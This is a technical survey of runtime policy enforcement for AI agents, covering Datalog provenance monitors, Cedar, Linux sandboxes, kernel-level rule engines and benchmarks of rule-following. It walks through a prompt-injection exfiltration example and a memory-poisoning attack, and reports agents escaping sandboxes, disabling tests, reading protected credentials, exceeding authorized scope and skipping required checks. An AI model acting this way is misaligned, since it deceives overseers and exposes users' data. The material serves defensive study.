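*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a monitor first released in February 2026 under the name PCAS. FORGE records provenance as a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge from one event to a later one means that the later event may depend on the earlier one. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates rules over this graph in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for database queries.

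Here is how R3 works in the recall example, with an attack added:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on | Carries Alice's data | Influenced by untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Alice asks for a refund if the supplier has recalled her blender | nothing earlier | no | no |
| e2 | The agent calls a tool to fetch the recall page | e1 | no | no |
| e3 | The page arrives, with a planted request to email the customer's record to `returns@evil.example` | e2 | no | yes |
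| e4 | The agent calls a tool to get Alice's record | e1–e3 | no | yes |
| e5 | The record arrives | e4 | yes | yes |
| e6 | The agent calls `send_email` with the attacker's address | e1–e5 | yes | yes |

The agent's calls depend on everything in the model's input at that point, while a tool result depends directly on the call that produced it. Three Datalog rules can express R3, with an exception for sending customers their own data:

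```
HasData(e, c) :- CustomerRecord(e, c).
HasData(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasData(f, c).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a, to), HasData(a, c), not EmailOnFile(c, to).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". When the agent proposes e6, the shop's labels show that e5 contains Alice's record, so `HasData(e5, alice)` holds. Since e6 depends on e5, `HasData(e6, alice)` also holds. The email goes to an outside address that isn't on file for Alice, so FORGE derives `Deny(e6)`, blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

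The rules would have allowed the agent to email a receipt to Alice's own address. But if the agent had also opened Bob's record earlier in the session, the receipt would count as carrying Bob's data, and the rules would block it even if it didn't mention Bob. The rules would also close the leak described in the theory section, where an agent reveals a customer's medical history by its choice between two web pages. If the shop counts a page request as an external send, the rules block all page requests after the agent opens a record, regardless of the page, so the agent has to finish its web searches first.

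The corresponding rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* blocks an external send only if untrusted text and sensitive data have both influenced it. This would also stop e6, but it would not stop another case that R3 forbids, in which an agent mails Alice's record to the wrong supplier by mistake, with no attacker involved.

R1 and R4 (do not end the session while a promised refund is unpaid) each take one rule, assuming that the shop's tools report promises and payments:

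```
Deny(a) :- OpensOrder(a, o), Owner(o, c), not IdentityConfirmed(c).
Deny(a) :- EndsSession(a), Promised(o), not Paid(o).
```

R2 can also be written in Datalog, as a rule that compares the refund's destination with the results of earlier lookups. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a rule that a gift card must be a day old would need explicit arithmetic on timestamps.

### Checking where one argument came from

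In a single conversation, the graph has much the same weakness as a label on the whole context. FORGE can do better by checking where individual arguments came from.

The policy its developers wrote for AgentDojo lets an agent send something after reading untrusted text only if the destination appears in the user's request or in a list the operator maintains. The user must also have asked for that type of action. For example, a request to summarize a file doesn't authorize the agent to delete one.

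Requests that describe a target without naming it are harder. If a user says "delete the largest file", the file's ID appears only in a listing that a tool returns, along with the IDs of all the other files. The policy therefore finds the largest file in the listing and allows the agent to delete only that one. At first, the agent could get around this check by deleting the right file, fetching a new listing in which the next file was now the largest, and deleting that one too. An attacker could also arrange for a search to return only the file they wanted deleted. The developers added a rule that blocks the deletion if any listing the agent has received points to a different file. A shop would need similar care with "refund my most expensive order".

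### Why evaluation ends, and why denials win

A monitor has to reach a verdict before each action, so evaluating its rules must always finish. Basic Datalog guarantees this because its rules can only combine values that already appear in the facts or the policy, and there are finitely many of those. With six events and two customers, for instance, there are at most twelve possible `HasData` facts. Evaluation applies the rules repeatedly and stops when a pass adds no new facts.

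FORGE also requires stratified negation, which means the engine must be able to finish computing a predicate before any rule uses its negation. This excludes rules such as "P holds if P does not hold", which have no sensible answer. Every policy then gives exactly one result for a given set of facts. For a fixed policy, the computation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, for example to process text, and the argument doesn't cover these functions. A function that never returns would stall the check, and one that keeps creating new values inside a recursive rule could make the evaluation run forever.

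When rules conflict, FORGE and Cedar both give priority to the denial, a convention called deny-overrides. If FORGE derives `Deny(a)`, it blocks the action even if another rule derives `Allow(a)`. A security team can therefore add a prohibition without reading every permission that other teams have written, but any exception has to go into the prohibition itself. An `Allow` rule for receipts would not override R3, so the exception for Alice's own address is in the `Deny` rule. If FORGE derives neither `Allow(a)` nor `Deny(a)`, it uses a default that the operator has chosen, whereas Cedar always denies the action in that case.

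Progent uses deny-overrides within a policy but not between layers of policies. A company can place a fixed policy above the one generated for each task, and the higher layer's explicit decision is final. If the company's layer explicitly allows a call, a task-level rule that forbids it has no effect.

### What has to be trusted

Any guarantee these systems give depends on components they can't check themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the underlying operating system, plus the labels and the software that propagates them if the system uses information-flow control.

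A policy engine must at least intercept tool calls. FORGE hooks into the functions that popular agent frameworks use to run tools, and into two common Python libraries for web requests, but it misses code that opens a raw network connection. AEGIS, a tool-call firewall (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), also misses calls made outside the client software it has modified. The operating-system limits in the next section can catch some of what these systems miss.

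Data labels are hard to get right. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and a policy against sending private data would have prevented the leak only if the appointment's title had been labelled private. Labelling every record by hand takes a lot of work, and automatic labelling makes mistakes.

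The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such annotations optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring each tool to declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A declaration could also be "unsure", and the agent would then have to ask a person. Someone would still have to verify the declarations for tools from an open marketplace.

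A correct label can also be lost when an agent saves text to memory. In one attack described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, text planted in a document or website caused the ChatGPT app for macOS to save malicious instructions in its memory feature. The app later read them back as if they were the user's own preferences and sent the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker. A system that labels everything in memory as trusted would make the same mistake, so the agent has to save the label with the text.

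The other conditions from the theory section still apply. The agent must be unable to change the policy or the monitor, and the policy must match what its author intended.

### When a check fails

If a check crashes, times out or lacks a fact it needs, a system that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open lets it through.

If a Cedar policy causes an error, for example by referring to a field that doesn't exist, Cedar ignores that policy and evaluates the rest. Ignoring a faulty `permit` can at worst block actions that should be allowed, but ignoring a faulty `forbid` can allow actions that should be blocked. Suppose a shop permits refunds in general but forbids any above $500, and the programmer mistypes `context.amount` as `context.amuont` in the `forbid` policy. Cedar would then ignore the limit and approve a refund of $5,000.

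Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe the remedy, a validator that checks policies in advance against a description of the application's data. They proved in Lean that policies that pass never cause type errors, as long as requests match the same description. The validator would reject the misspelling `amuont`. It is optional, so a team that relies on `forbid` policies should require it.

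Missing facts cause a less noticeable failure. Datalog treats any fact that it can't derive as false. If nobody has labelled Alice's record as a customer record, the R3 rules derive no denial and the email goes out, so R3 fails open. R1 fails closed, because if the fact that she passed the identity check is missing, `not IdentityConfirmed` is true and the agent can't open her order. FORGE's AgentDojo policy had a similar gap. A call that gives no destination trivially satisfies a rule that every destination must be authorized, so FORGE's developers added a rule to block such calls.

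Yuan and colleagues designed AEGIS to fail closed. It scans the text in a call's arguments for patterns typical of attacks, down to 32 levels of nesting. An attacker could try to hide something deeper, so AEGIS treats any call it can't scan completely as suspicious.

For refunds, failing closed (blocking the call when the check crashes) is the better choice. An attacker who can crash the check can then stop all refunds, but a delayed refund is easier to put right than a stolen one. Failing closed would be a poor choice for a tool that freezes a compromised account, because blocking the call leaves the thief with access.

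### Classifiers as predicates

R5 (do not pressure the customer) has no deterministic test, but FORGE can still include it in a policy by calling a model judge from inside a rule:

```
Deny(a) :- SendsMessage(a, text),
           llm_check("Does this press the customer to give up a refund?", text).
```

FORGE uses `llm_check` in OpenClaw, a personal agent that talks to several people on its owner's behalf. In one example, a manager asks whether the owner, Alex, is free for a meeting. The agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with parents and stress about a failed pitch. A rule has a model check whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence, and blocks it. The agent then rewrites the draft using only the rejected text and the feedback, without access to the original records, and the second version gives only the times.

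As with any model judge, the guarantee then covers only the messages that the classifier flags. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* acknowledges that such checks are "inherently probabilistic" and that their error rates under attack are unknown. Retries can increase the chance that a violation gets through. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of messages that break R5, and an agent keeps rewording a blocked message without removing the pressure. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

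The effect of a classifier's mistakes depends on where the policy uses it. In the rule above, a mistake can let a pressuring message through or block a harmless one, but it can't affect R1 or R2, because deny-overrides preserves their denials. A classifier that grants exceptions is more dangerous. If a shop used one to decide whether a customer had a good reason to receive a refund on a different card, a single wrong "yes" would override R2.

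It also matters who wrote the classifier's input. FORGE's AgentDojo policy uses a function to decide whether the user asked for a certain type of action. The function receives only the user's original request, so text planted in a web page can't influence the answer. This works for a personal assistant, but it doesn't protect the refund agent if the thief wrote the request.

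## Operating-system sandboxes: limits below the tool call

Checking a tool call before it runs works well for a refund, because the arguments describe the whole action, but it works badly for a tool that runs commands. Suppose the shop wants a monthly summary of refunds and gives its agent a shell for the purpose. The agent writes a script and then proposes this call:

```json
{ "name": "bash", "input": { "command": "python3 summary.py" } }
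```

The tool call would look the same whether the script adds up some numbers or posts the whole customer file to a website. Reading the script first helps only up to a point, since it can start other programs or fetch more code. *Tether* points out that running the command to observe its effects may leak the data before the monitor can respond. A monitor that keeps a history can also miss what the script does. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), the agent software's own trace may omit the actions of scripts and child processes.

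### What reaches the kernel

A program can't open a file, start another program or contact another machine by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each request is a system call. If `summary.py` leaks the customer file, the kernel receives roughly this sequence:

| System call | Effect |
|---|---|
| `execve` | starts `python3` |
| `openat`, `read` | opens and reads `/data/customers.csv` |
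| `connect` | opens a connection to 203.0.113.9, port 443 |
| `sendto` | sends data over the connection |

A tool call, a compiled program and a one-line shell command can perform the same action through much the same operating-system calls. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) relies on this by placing a monitor at the boundary of a virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts all arrive as the same file and network operations. But these operations reveal little about what an action is for, so a refund looks to the monitor like any other encrypted message sent to a server.

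### What each mechanism restricts

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access and that of every program it starts afterwards. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules that list directory trees, the operations allowed inside them, and the network ports a process may use. A restricted process can add limits but never remove them, so a hijacked agent can't undo its own sandbox. The network rules cover port numbers but not addresses, so a rule that allows port 443, which carries most web traffic, allows connections to an attacker's server as well as to the payment provider.

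Seccomp, also part of Linux, filters system calls by their number and raw arguments. It can block `connect` completely. But a program that opens a file passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and a seccomp filter can't read the name stored there. The filter can therefore block opening files altogether, but not based on which file is being opened. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes seccomp as a tool for building sandboxes, not as a sandbox in itself.

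Developers therefore combine mechanisms. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux uses Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. On macOS, it uses Apple's built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, for both. The platforms can differ in subtle ways. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a sandbox tool that protects certain configuration files from the agent. The macOS version checks each write as it happens, while the Linux version lists the protected files at launch and misses any that the agent creates later.

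A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how Linux does this, chiefly through namespaces, which separate the group's process numbers, network settings and file mounts. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own, which strengthens the separation but also hides the agent from a company's security software. No isolation is absolute, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

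The last mechanism is a network allow-list. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that compares each destination with the list. The policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. However, the list doesn't limit what a program can do at an allowed domain. If the list includes the shop's cloud storage provider, the agent can upload files to anyone's account with that provider. Anthropic encountered this problem when planted text led an agent to send a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own API, which the product needed in order to work.

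### What a sandbox can do for the five rules

A sandbox can express only part of one of the five rules, R3 (send customer data to no outside address). If it blocks the agent's processes from connecting to any outside address, they can't send customer data to one. But the refund agent has to reach a payment service and a mail server, and a sandbox that lets it email Alice a receipt through that server also lets it email customer data to a thief.

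An agent that runs on a hosted model sends everything it reads to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox, as Anthropic notes. R3, read literally, forbids this, so the shop has to decide that the provider counts as inside, as Hempel and colleagues also assume.

The other rules concern things that the kernel has no record of:

- R1 (confirm identity before opening an order) depends on whose order it is, but requests for Alice's order and Bob's order travel over the same database connection.
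- R2 (refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card) depends on one field inside an encrypted request.
- R4 (leave no promised refund unpaid) starts from a sentence in a chat.
- R5 (do not pressure the customer) is about tone.

A sandbox can still help with R1 and R2 indirectly. If the shop keeps the payment key and the database password outside the sandbox, the agent's scripts can't issue refunds or open orders directly and have to go through the shop's tools, where the policy engine checks every call. The sandbox then provides the complete mediation that the engine's guarantee depends on.

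### Why "permission denied" can leave an agent stuck

When a sandbox blocks an operation, the program usually gets a short error such as "Operation not permitted". The agent can't tell from this whether it mistyped a path, lacks a privilege or broke a rule, and each problem needs a different response.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured how coding agents behave in this position by planting obstacles in 102 software repair tasks, such as a source folder the agent has no right to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents across eight models had enough evidence to recognize this after about 7.5 steps. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued until the 80-step budget ran out. In some runs, the agent tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests, and every such tool call the team detected came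 after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

Adding a tool for requesting human help, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget to 6.7%. A small drawback was that in ten runs the agent asked for help with temporary faults that would have cleared. These obstacles were faults, not policies, but a policy that returns the same bare error would put an agent in the same position.

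Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models and found that the same guidance about an error can lead to different next actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. In one of their designs, the failed call stays in the history and a new message repeats the error with a sentence of advice, such as "retry" or "tell the user". On one benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion, but it made no measurable difference on another benchmark.

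### ActPlane: rules in the kernel, with reasons

*ActPlane* (June 2026) tries to get the kernel's coverage without its opaque errors. Suppose a coding agent maintains the shop's refund software, and the shop wants no commit unless the tests have passed. In ActPlane's language, the rule could be:

```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule tested-refund-code:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
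  since write "refunds/**/*.py"
  because "The refund code changed. Run pytest, then commit."
```

The first line attaches a label to the agent's process, and every program that process starts inherits the label. A commit from inside a script therefore counts as the agent's commit. The rule allows it only if `pytest` has finished successfully since the last change to the refund code. Otherwise ActPlane stops the commit and passes the text after `because` to the agent. (An agent that deletes a failing test can also get `pytest` to finish successfully.)

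A compiler turns the rules into tables for an eBPF program, a small program that Linux can run safely inside the kernel. Labels also spread through files and connections. If a process reads the customer file, it acquires that file's label, and another rule can then block its outside connections. Since labels are permanent, the shop would have to exempt the model provider's address, or the agent would stop working after reading its first customer record.

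A rule can have one of three effects. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process just afterwards, and `notify` only sends advice. Ending `git` just after it starts may be soon enough to prevent a commit, but ending a process after it has sent a file is too late to stop the transfer. The kernel imposes part of this limit. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that a monitor of this kind can prevent only events that pass through one of the kernel's security hooks, and can only detect the rest.

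Instruction files rarely name the exact test command, but an agent can find it in the project, so ActPlane lets agents write rules themselves. For safety, an agent can add rules but cannot weaken those loaded before it started. The agent's own rules can serve as reminders to a cooperative agent of what it meant to do, but they don't protect against a hijacked one. *ContractWarden* (2026) has the narrower aim of putting a small, human-authorized boundary around valuable assets.

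### How ActPlane performed

The main test used 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced two traces that obeyed it and three that broke it: one through a direct tool call, one through a script and one through an action hidden in a harmless-looking file. The team replayed all 190 traces under each system and let the tested agent continue for up to five steps. A model judge then decided whether the agent had ended up complying.

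| System | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly blocked (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews each call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on each call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES (data labels on tool calls) | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

This is the basis for the claim that ActPlane resolves 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives. The 3.2 figure compares ActPlane with its own engine without reasons. Against the other three systems, the ratio is 2.0 to 2.3. Most of that advantage comes from the script and hidden traces, which the team included because tool-level checks can't observe them. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations.

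Comparing the two ActPlane versions is more informative. They detected nearly the same share of violations, 77.2% with reasons and 75.4% without. But the agent complied after 97.7% of detections when it received a reason and after only 31.4% when it didn't. Reasons also seem to increase the number of wrongly blocked traces, which rose from 1 to 18. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18. Perhaps an agent abandons permitted work when it gets a clear but mistaken explanation, but not when it gets a vague error.

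A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks that can be completed only with an unsafe side effect, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, a language model read the description and wrote rules for it. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Many descriptions named the file or command to protect, which made the rules easier to write. The model would not have this help against an instruction planted in a document that the agent opens halfway through a task.

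On 21 coding tasks, ActPlane raised a benchmark's score for following the user's request by 9.9 points but its compliance score by only 2.8 points.

ActPlane added little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it increased the time to replay an agent session by 1.9% and the time to compile the Linux kernel, a much heavier load on the system, by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends responding to a blocked action.

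ActPlane doesn't inspect what a file contains or what an agent writes in a chat. It also misses changes inside a separate service, such as a database, and this explains some of the 28 unsafe tasks it failed to stop. A rule about the `git` command doesn't cover another program that does the same job, but rules on file writes and connections still apply to that program. These gaps are serious for the refund agent because its orders are stored in a database and it makes promises in a chat.

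### Running a command before deciding on it

*Tether* waits until a command's effects are known before deciding whether to allow them. It runs each command on a throwaway copy of the file system, holds network requests at a proxy, and infers from the system calls what the command did. If the policy permits those actions, Tether applies the changes, and otherwise it discards them. Because it labels individual files, it can allow an agent to upload `report.txt`, then refuse the identical command after the agent has copied customer data into that file.

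System calls show which files a program opened but not how it used them, so Tether assumes the program passed on any data it could have read. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label. A search through every folder opens the secret files too, and Tether then restricts the agent as if it had read them. This kind of mistake caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

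Tether can't yet follow data through databases or background processes, so a strict policy has to block both, which would rule out most of the refund agent's work. It also can't recognize harmful code that an agent writes into a file it may edit. On its two benchmarks, 28.2% and 22.1% of the recorded runs required a language model to read the content.

KAIROS, a monitor by Hempel and colleagues, holds back only the actions that its policy doesn't clearly allow or forbid. In their example, an agent setting up a project follows a web page's advice and installs a script that runs at every commit. This could be ordinary setup or an attack, so KAIROS keeps the change in a temporary copy while the agent continues. When the agent commits, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks this, and a language model or a person can discard the script on that evidence. KAIROS is a practical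 version of the edit automata from the theory section, and it has the same limit, because it can't hold back a network request if the agent needs the reply to continue.

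## Experiments on rules stated only in the prompt

Runtime enforcement takes work to set up and sometimes blocks actions the operator would have allowed. Whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how often an agent breaks its rules when nothing enforces them. Researchers measure this by giving an agent a written policy and a set of tools, letting it work, and then checking whether its actions followed the policy.

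### Following a written procedure

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 663 tasks in five settings, including a bank and a library. The agent reads its constraints in the prompt, while a second copy of the environment has the same constraints in code. A run passes only if the agent takes no action whose conditions are unmet, leaves the database in the same state as the coded version would, and makes the required checks first, so an agent that correctly guesses a customer is eligible without checking still fails.

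GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. The team tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only on the 130 healthcare tasks, where it passed 92%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly useful as a historical baseline.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on standard operating procedures, the step-by-step manuals that companies write for their staff. Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of 1,811 tasks. But the score depends on the final answer, which an agent can get right without following the manual.

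*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, October 2026) tested four open-weight models (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B) with SOP-Bench procedures in their system prompts and counted which of the prescribed tools each agent called. Depending on the model, agents met the lenient threshold of calling at least half of those tools in 76% to 95% of about 1,880 trials. Kimi K2.5 called every expected tool in 89% of trials and GLM 5 in 87%.

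The worst results came from a procedure for vetting businesses, where 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure. A refund agent that behaved like this would often pay the right amount to the right card without confirming the customer's identity, which R1 requires before the agent opens an order.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), from the group that later built MENTOR, tests agents on 285 tasks in six domains. Code checks the whole trace to see which calls the agent made, which forbidden calls it avoided and in what order it acted. Six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task five times.

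Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because the agent never made a call that the manual required, 20% because it made a forbidden call, and only 2% because it made calls in the wrong order. Most of the skipped calls were lookups. In one task, a customer wants to swap an item and charge the difference to a card. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups, which showed that the order could no longer be changed, and did not try to modify it in any of its five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it in all five attempts.

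### Too many rules

Models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote text that had to follow 10 to 160 rules at once, such as required words, forbidden words and a set number of paragraphs. Code checked every rule. Each model made 960 attempts across six rule counts, four rule formats and two rule placements. By 80 rules, no response from any model obeyed all of them, whatever the format or placement.

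Requiring a response to follow every rule is a harsh standard. A model that independently obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in only about one response in 60. The share of rules followed declines more gradually as rules are added. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model included 68% of the words when given 500.

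Kutomanov ran an experiment to estimate how many rules a model can follow. Each rule required replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules didn't interact and code could check every replacement. Across 642,430 checks, GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the rules applied to every word. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so current models probably have a higher limit.

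Unlike in these tests, most rules in a shop's policy don't apply to a given step. An agent answering a question about delivery can ignore the refund rules, but working out which rules apply is also difficult. Kutomanov cites a 2025 benchmark made from the prompts of real agent applications, in which the best model satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases.

### Long sessions

Models can also follow a rule less reliably as a conversation grows. Kutomanov summarizes SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to follow constraints over 50 turns and a model judge scored them. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. In an older test with dialogues of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points. This suggests that much of the loss came from models failing to find the rules among the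 rest of the input, and that reminders are an easy partial remedy.

Agents must also track what they have already done. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents a project plan and then asked for its steps out of order, cancelling some and returning to others. The agent had to perform each eligible step exactly once unless the user ordered it again. A program compared every action with the correct one.

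Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B completed 27% of these projects without an error. Stating the once-only rule in the brief raised this to 38%, and adding an accurate checklist to every turn raised it to 55%. In one run, the model wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then performed it again. In the shop, this could mean paying a refund twice. Letting the model reason at every turn improved the results but didn't make the written record reliable. Without that reasoning, agents did better with their own unverified record than with an accurate one supplied to them.

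### Conflict and pressure

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests whether models keep to a rule when asked to break it, whereas in the tests so far the difficulty lies in the rules or the task. They ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts. In some conflicts, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids, and in others, text returned by a tool contains an instruction that the user never gave. Code checks whether the model kept to the higher-priority rule, with help from a model judge where the criterion depends on meaning.

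On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's request against the tool result in 69.6%. In comparable scenarios without a conflict, they succeeded 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, so most of the failures came from the conflict itself. (A later section covers attacks through tool results.)

Compliance also varied widely between kinds of rule. When the user's instructions went against the system prompt, models obeyed limits on a tool's arguments in 91.5% of cases but a complete ban on tools in 53.2%. R2 limits an argument, because it restricts where a refund may go. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt explicitly ruled out workarounds and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule.

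Some models tend to side with the user over the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports tests on eight models, and Llama-3.1-8B usually sided with the user. Its internal activations indicated which side would win, and adjusting them raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The model therefore still seemed to have access to the rule when it obeyed the user. The adjustment was tested on only one model and four conflicts about formatting, wording or style.

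A customer who argues is a harder test for an agent than a single forbidden request. In Li and colleagues' test, pass rates fell when constraints were complex or users tried to talk the agent out of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39% in healthcare and fell as low as 25%. R5 (do not pressure the customer) makes this harder for a refund agent, which has to refuse a persistent customer without becoming pushy.

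### Rules the model reads differently

Sometimes an agent acts on a different reading of a rule than its writer intended. Schabert and Peters tested this by rewriting SOP-Bench's manuals. Averaged over 12 domains, DeepSeek V3.2 gave the right answer on 61% of tasks with the original text and 83% with the rewritten text.

Adding words such as MUST and SHOULD made almost no difference by itself. The rewrites that worked also named the exact tool and parameters for each step, gave numerical thresholds and spelled out the exceptions. A programmer would need the same details to write a deterministic check, so a team that prepares its rules for formal enforcement may also find that the model follows the prompt better. But the clearer text also made shortcuts easier, and the share of correct answers that the model reached without following the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

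Careful readers can also disagree about what a manual requires. One of Anand and colleagues' tasks asks the agent only to diagnose a patient, but the manual says to deliver suitable food after certain tests. Their checks count the delivery as a mistake because the user didn't ask for it. An agent that followed the manual literally would therefore fail, though it isn't clear that it would be wrong.

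### Why an average hides unreliable runs

A compliance rate of 99% sounds high, but an agent makes many decisions in a run. If each of 100 decisions complies with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the chance of a run without a violation is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So nearly two runs in three would contain at least one violation. For 99% of runs to have no violations, the agent would have to comply in about 99.99% of its decisions. Pass^k multiplies probabilities in the same way, but across whole attempts instead of single decisions.

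Real errors are not independent, though, as Anand and colleagues' results on 31 telecom tasks show. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 56.8% of its attempts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, its results over five attempts would look very different from the measured ones:

| Outcome of five attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 5.9% | 45.2% |
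| At least one succeeds (pass@5) | 98.5% | 71.0% |

The model solved almost half the tasks every time and never solved 29% of them. With so few tasks, each measured figure is uncertain by about 16 to 18 points, but the results differ from independence by far more than that.

Errors cluster because the attempts use the same model and prompt, and often involve the same misunderstanding. An agent that misreads the rule on gift cards will misread it for every customer who has one. Mistakes also carry over within a session because the model's input includes its earlier actions. If the agent wrongly records that Alice has confirmed her identity, every later decision that relies on this record will be wrong too.

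The 37% figure can therefore be far too pessimistic for ordinary sessions. But clustering is bad for security. If 1% of refund requests involve a story that the agent always believes, its average compliance is still 99%, but a thief who discovers the story can succeed with it every time. Asking the same model to try again or review its own decision also helps less when it tends to repeat the same mistake.

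### Do newer models comply more often?

OpenAI's recent models have become clearly better at staying within the limits they are given. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.2 upheld the system prompt against the user in 90.8% of cases and GPT 5.4 in 98.3%. Against instructions in tool results, the rate rose from 89.3% to 97.2%. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether an agent exceeds its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

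This is a large improvement, but zero violations in a test doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. After 100 independent cases without a violation, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%.

Newer models don't do better on every test. Schabert and Peters cite results from a later version of SOP-Bench in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3% of tasks and the older Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4%. Opus belongs to a larger class of model, so this isn't a clean comparison between generations, but it does show that a newer model won't necessarily follow procedures better. In Eliav's test, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to produce a perfect response under 80 rules, as did the small open models.

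### The case for prompt-stated rules

For some rules, the prompt is the only practical place to start. A shop can state R5 in one sentence, without defining "pressure" in a form a program could evaluate. The model can apply that sentence to situations nobody foresaw, such as a customer mentioning a recent bereavement.

A rule in the prompt can also restrict what the agent says, which most of the monitors in earlier sections do not check. For example, it can forbid the agent to announce a larger refund than it paid. Models follow such rules fairly well. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, they stayed on permitted topics in 97.1% of cases and obeyed rules against disparagement in 96.4%, even though users asked them to do otherwise.

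Changing a prompt is quick and can improve compliance considerably, as the rewritten manuals show. A better model can also improve compliance without further work on the rules, as when GPT 5.4 outperformed GPT 5.2 on the same tests.

A shop should state R2 in the prompt even if a policy engine enforces it. The agent can then tell the customer where the refund may go, instead of promising another destination and having the engine block the call.

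### What the scores leave out

Controlled tests are best for comparing two models, or two versions of a prompt, on the same tasks. Their scores are less reliable for predicting how often an agent will break a shop's rules, partly because the tests have flaws.

Schabert and Peters found that one SOP-Bench tool, which is supposed to check a package's barcode, bases its answer on whether the order number is odd or even. In 41% of those tasks, an agent that followed the procedure faithfully got the wrong answer. Anand and colleagues had to correct or remove some of their own generated tests. A few required city names where the booking tool expected airport codes, and one accepted only cookies as a treatment although the manual listed other suitable foods. Their published results also seem to contain a labelling error. The percentages for retail fit a set of 57 tasks and those for airline a set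 of 44, but the paper lists 44 retail tasks and 57 airline ones. (The telecom figures used above don't have this problem.)

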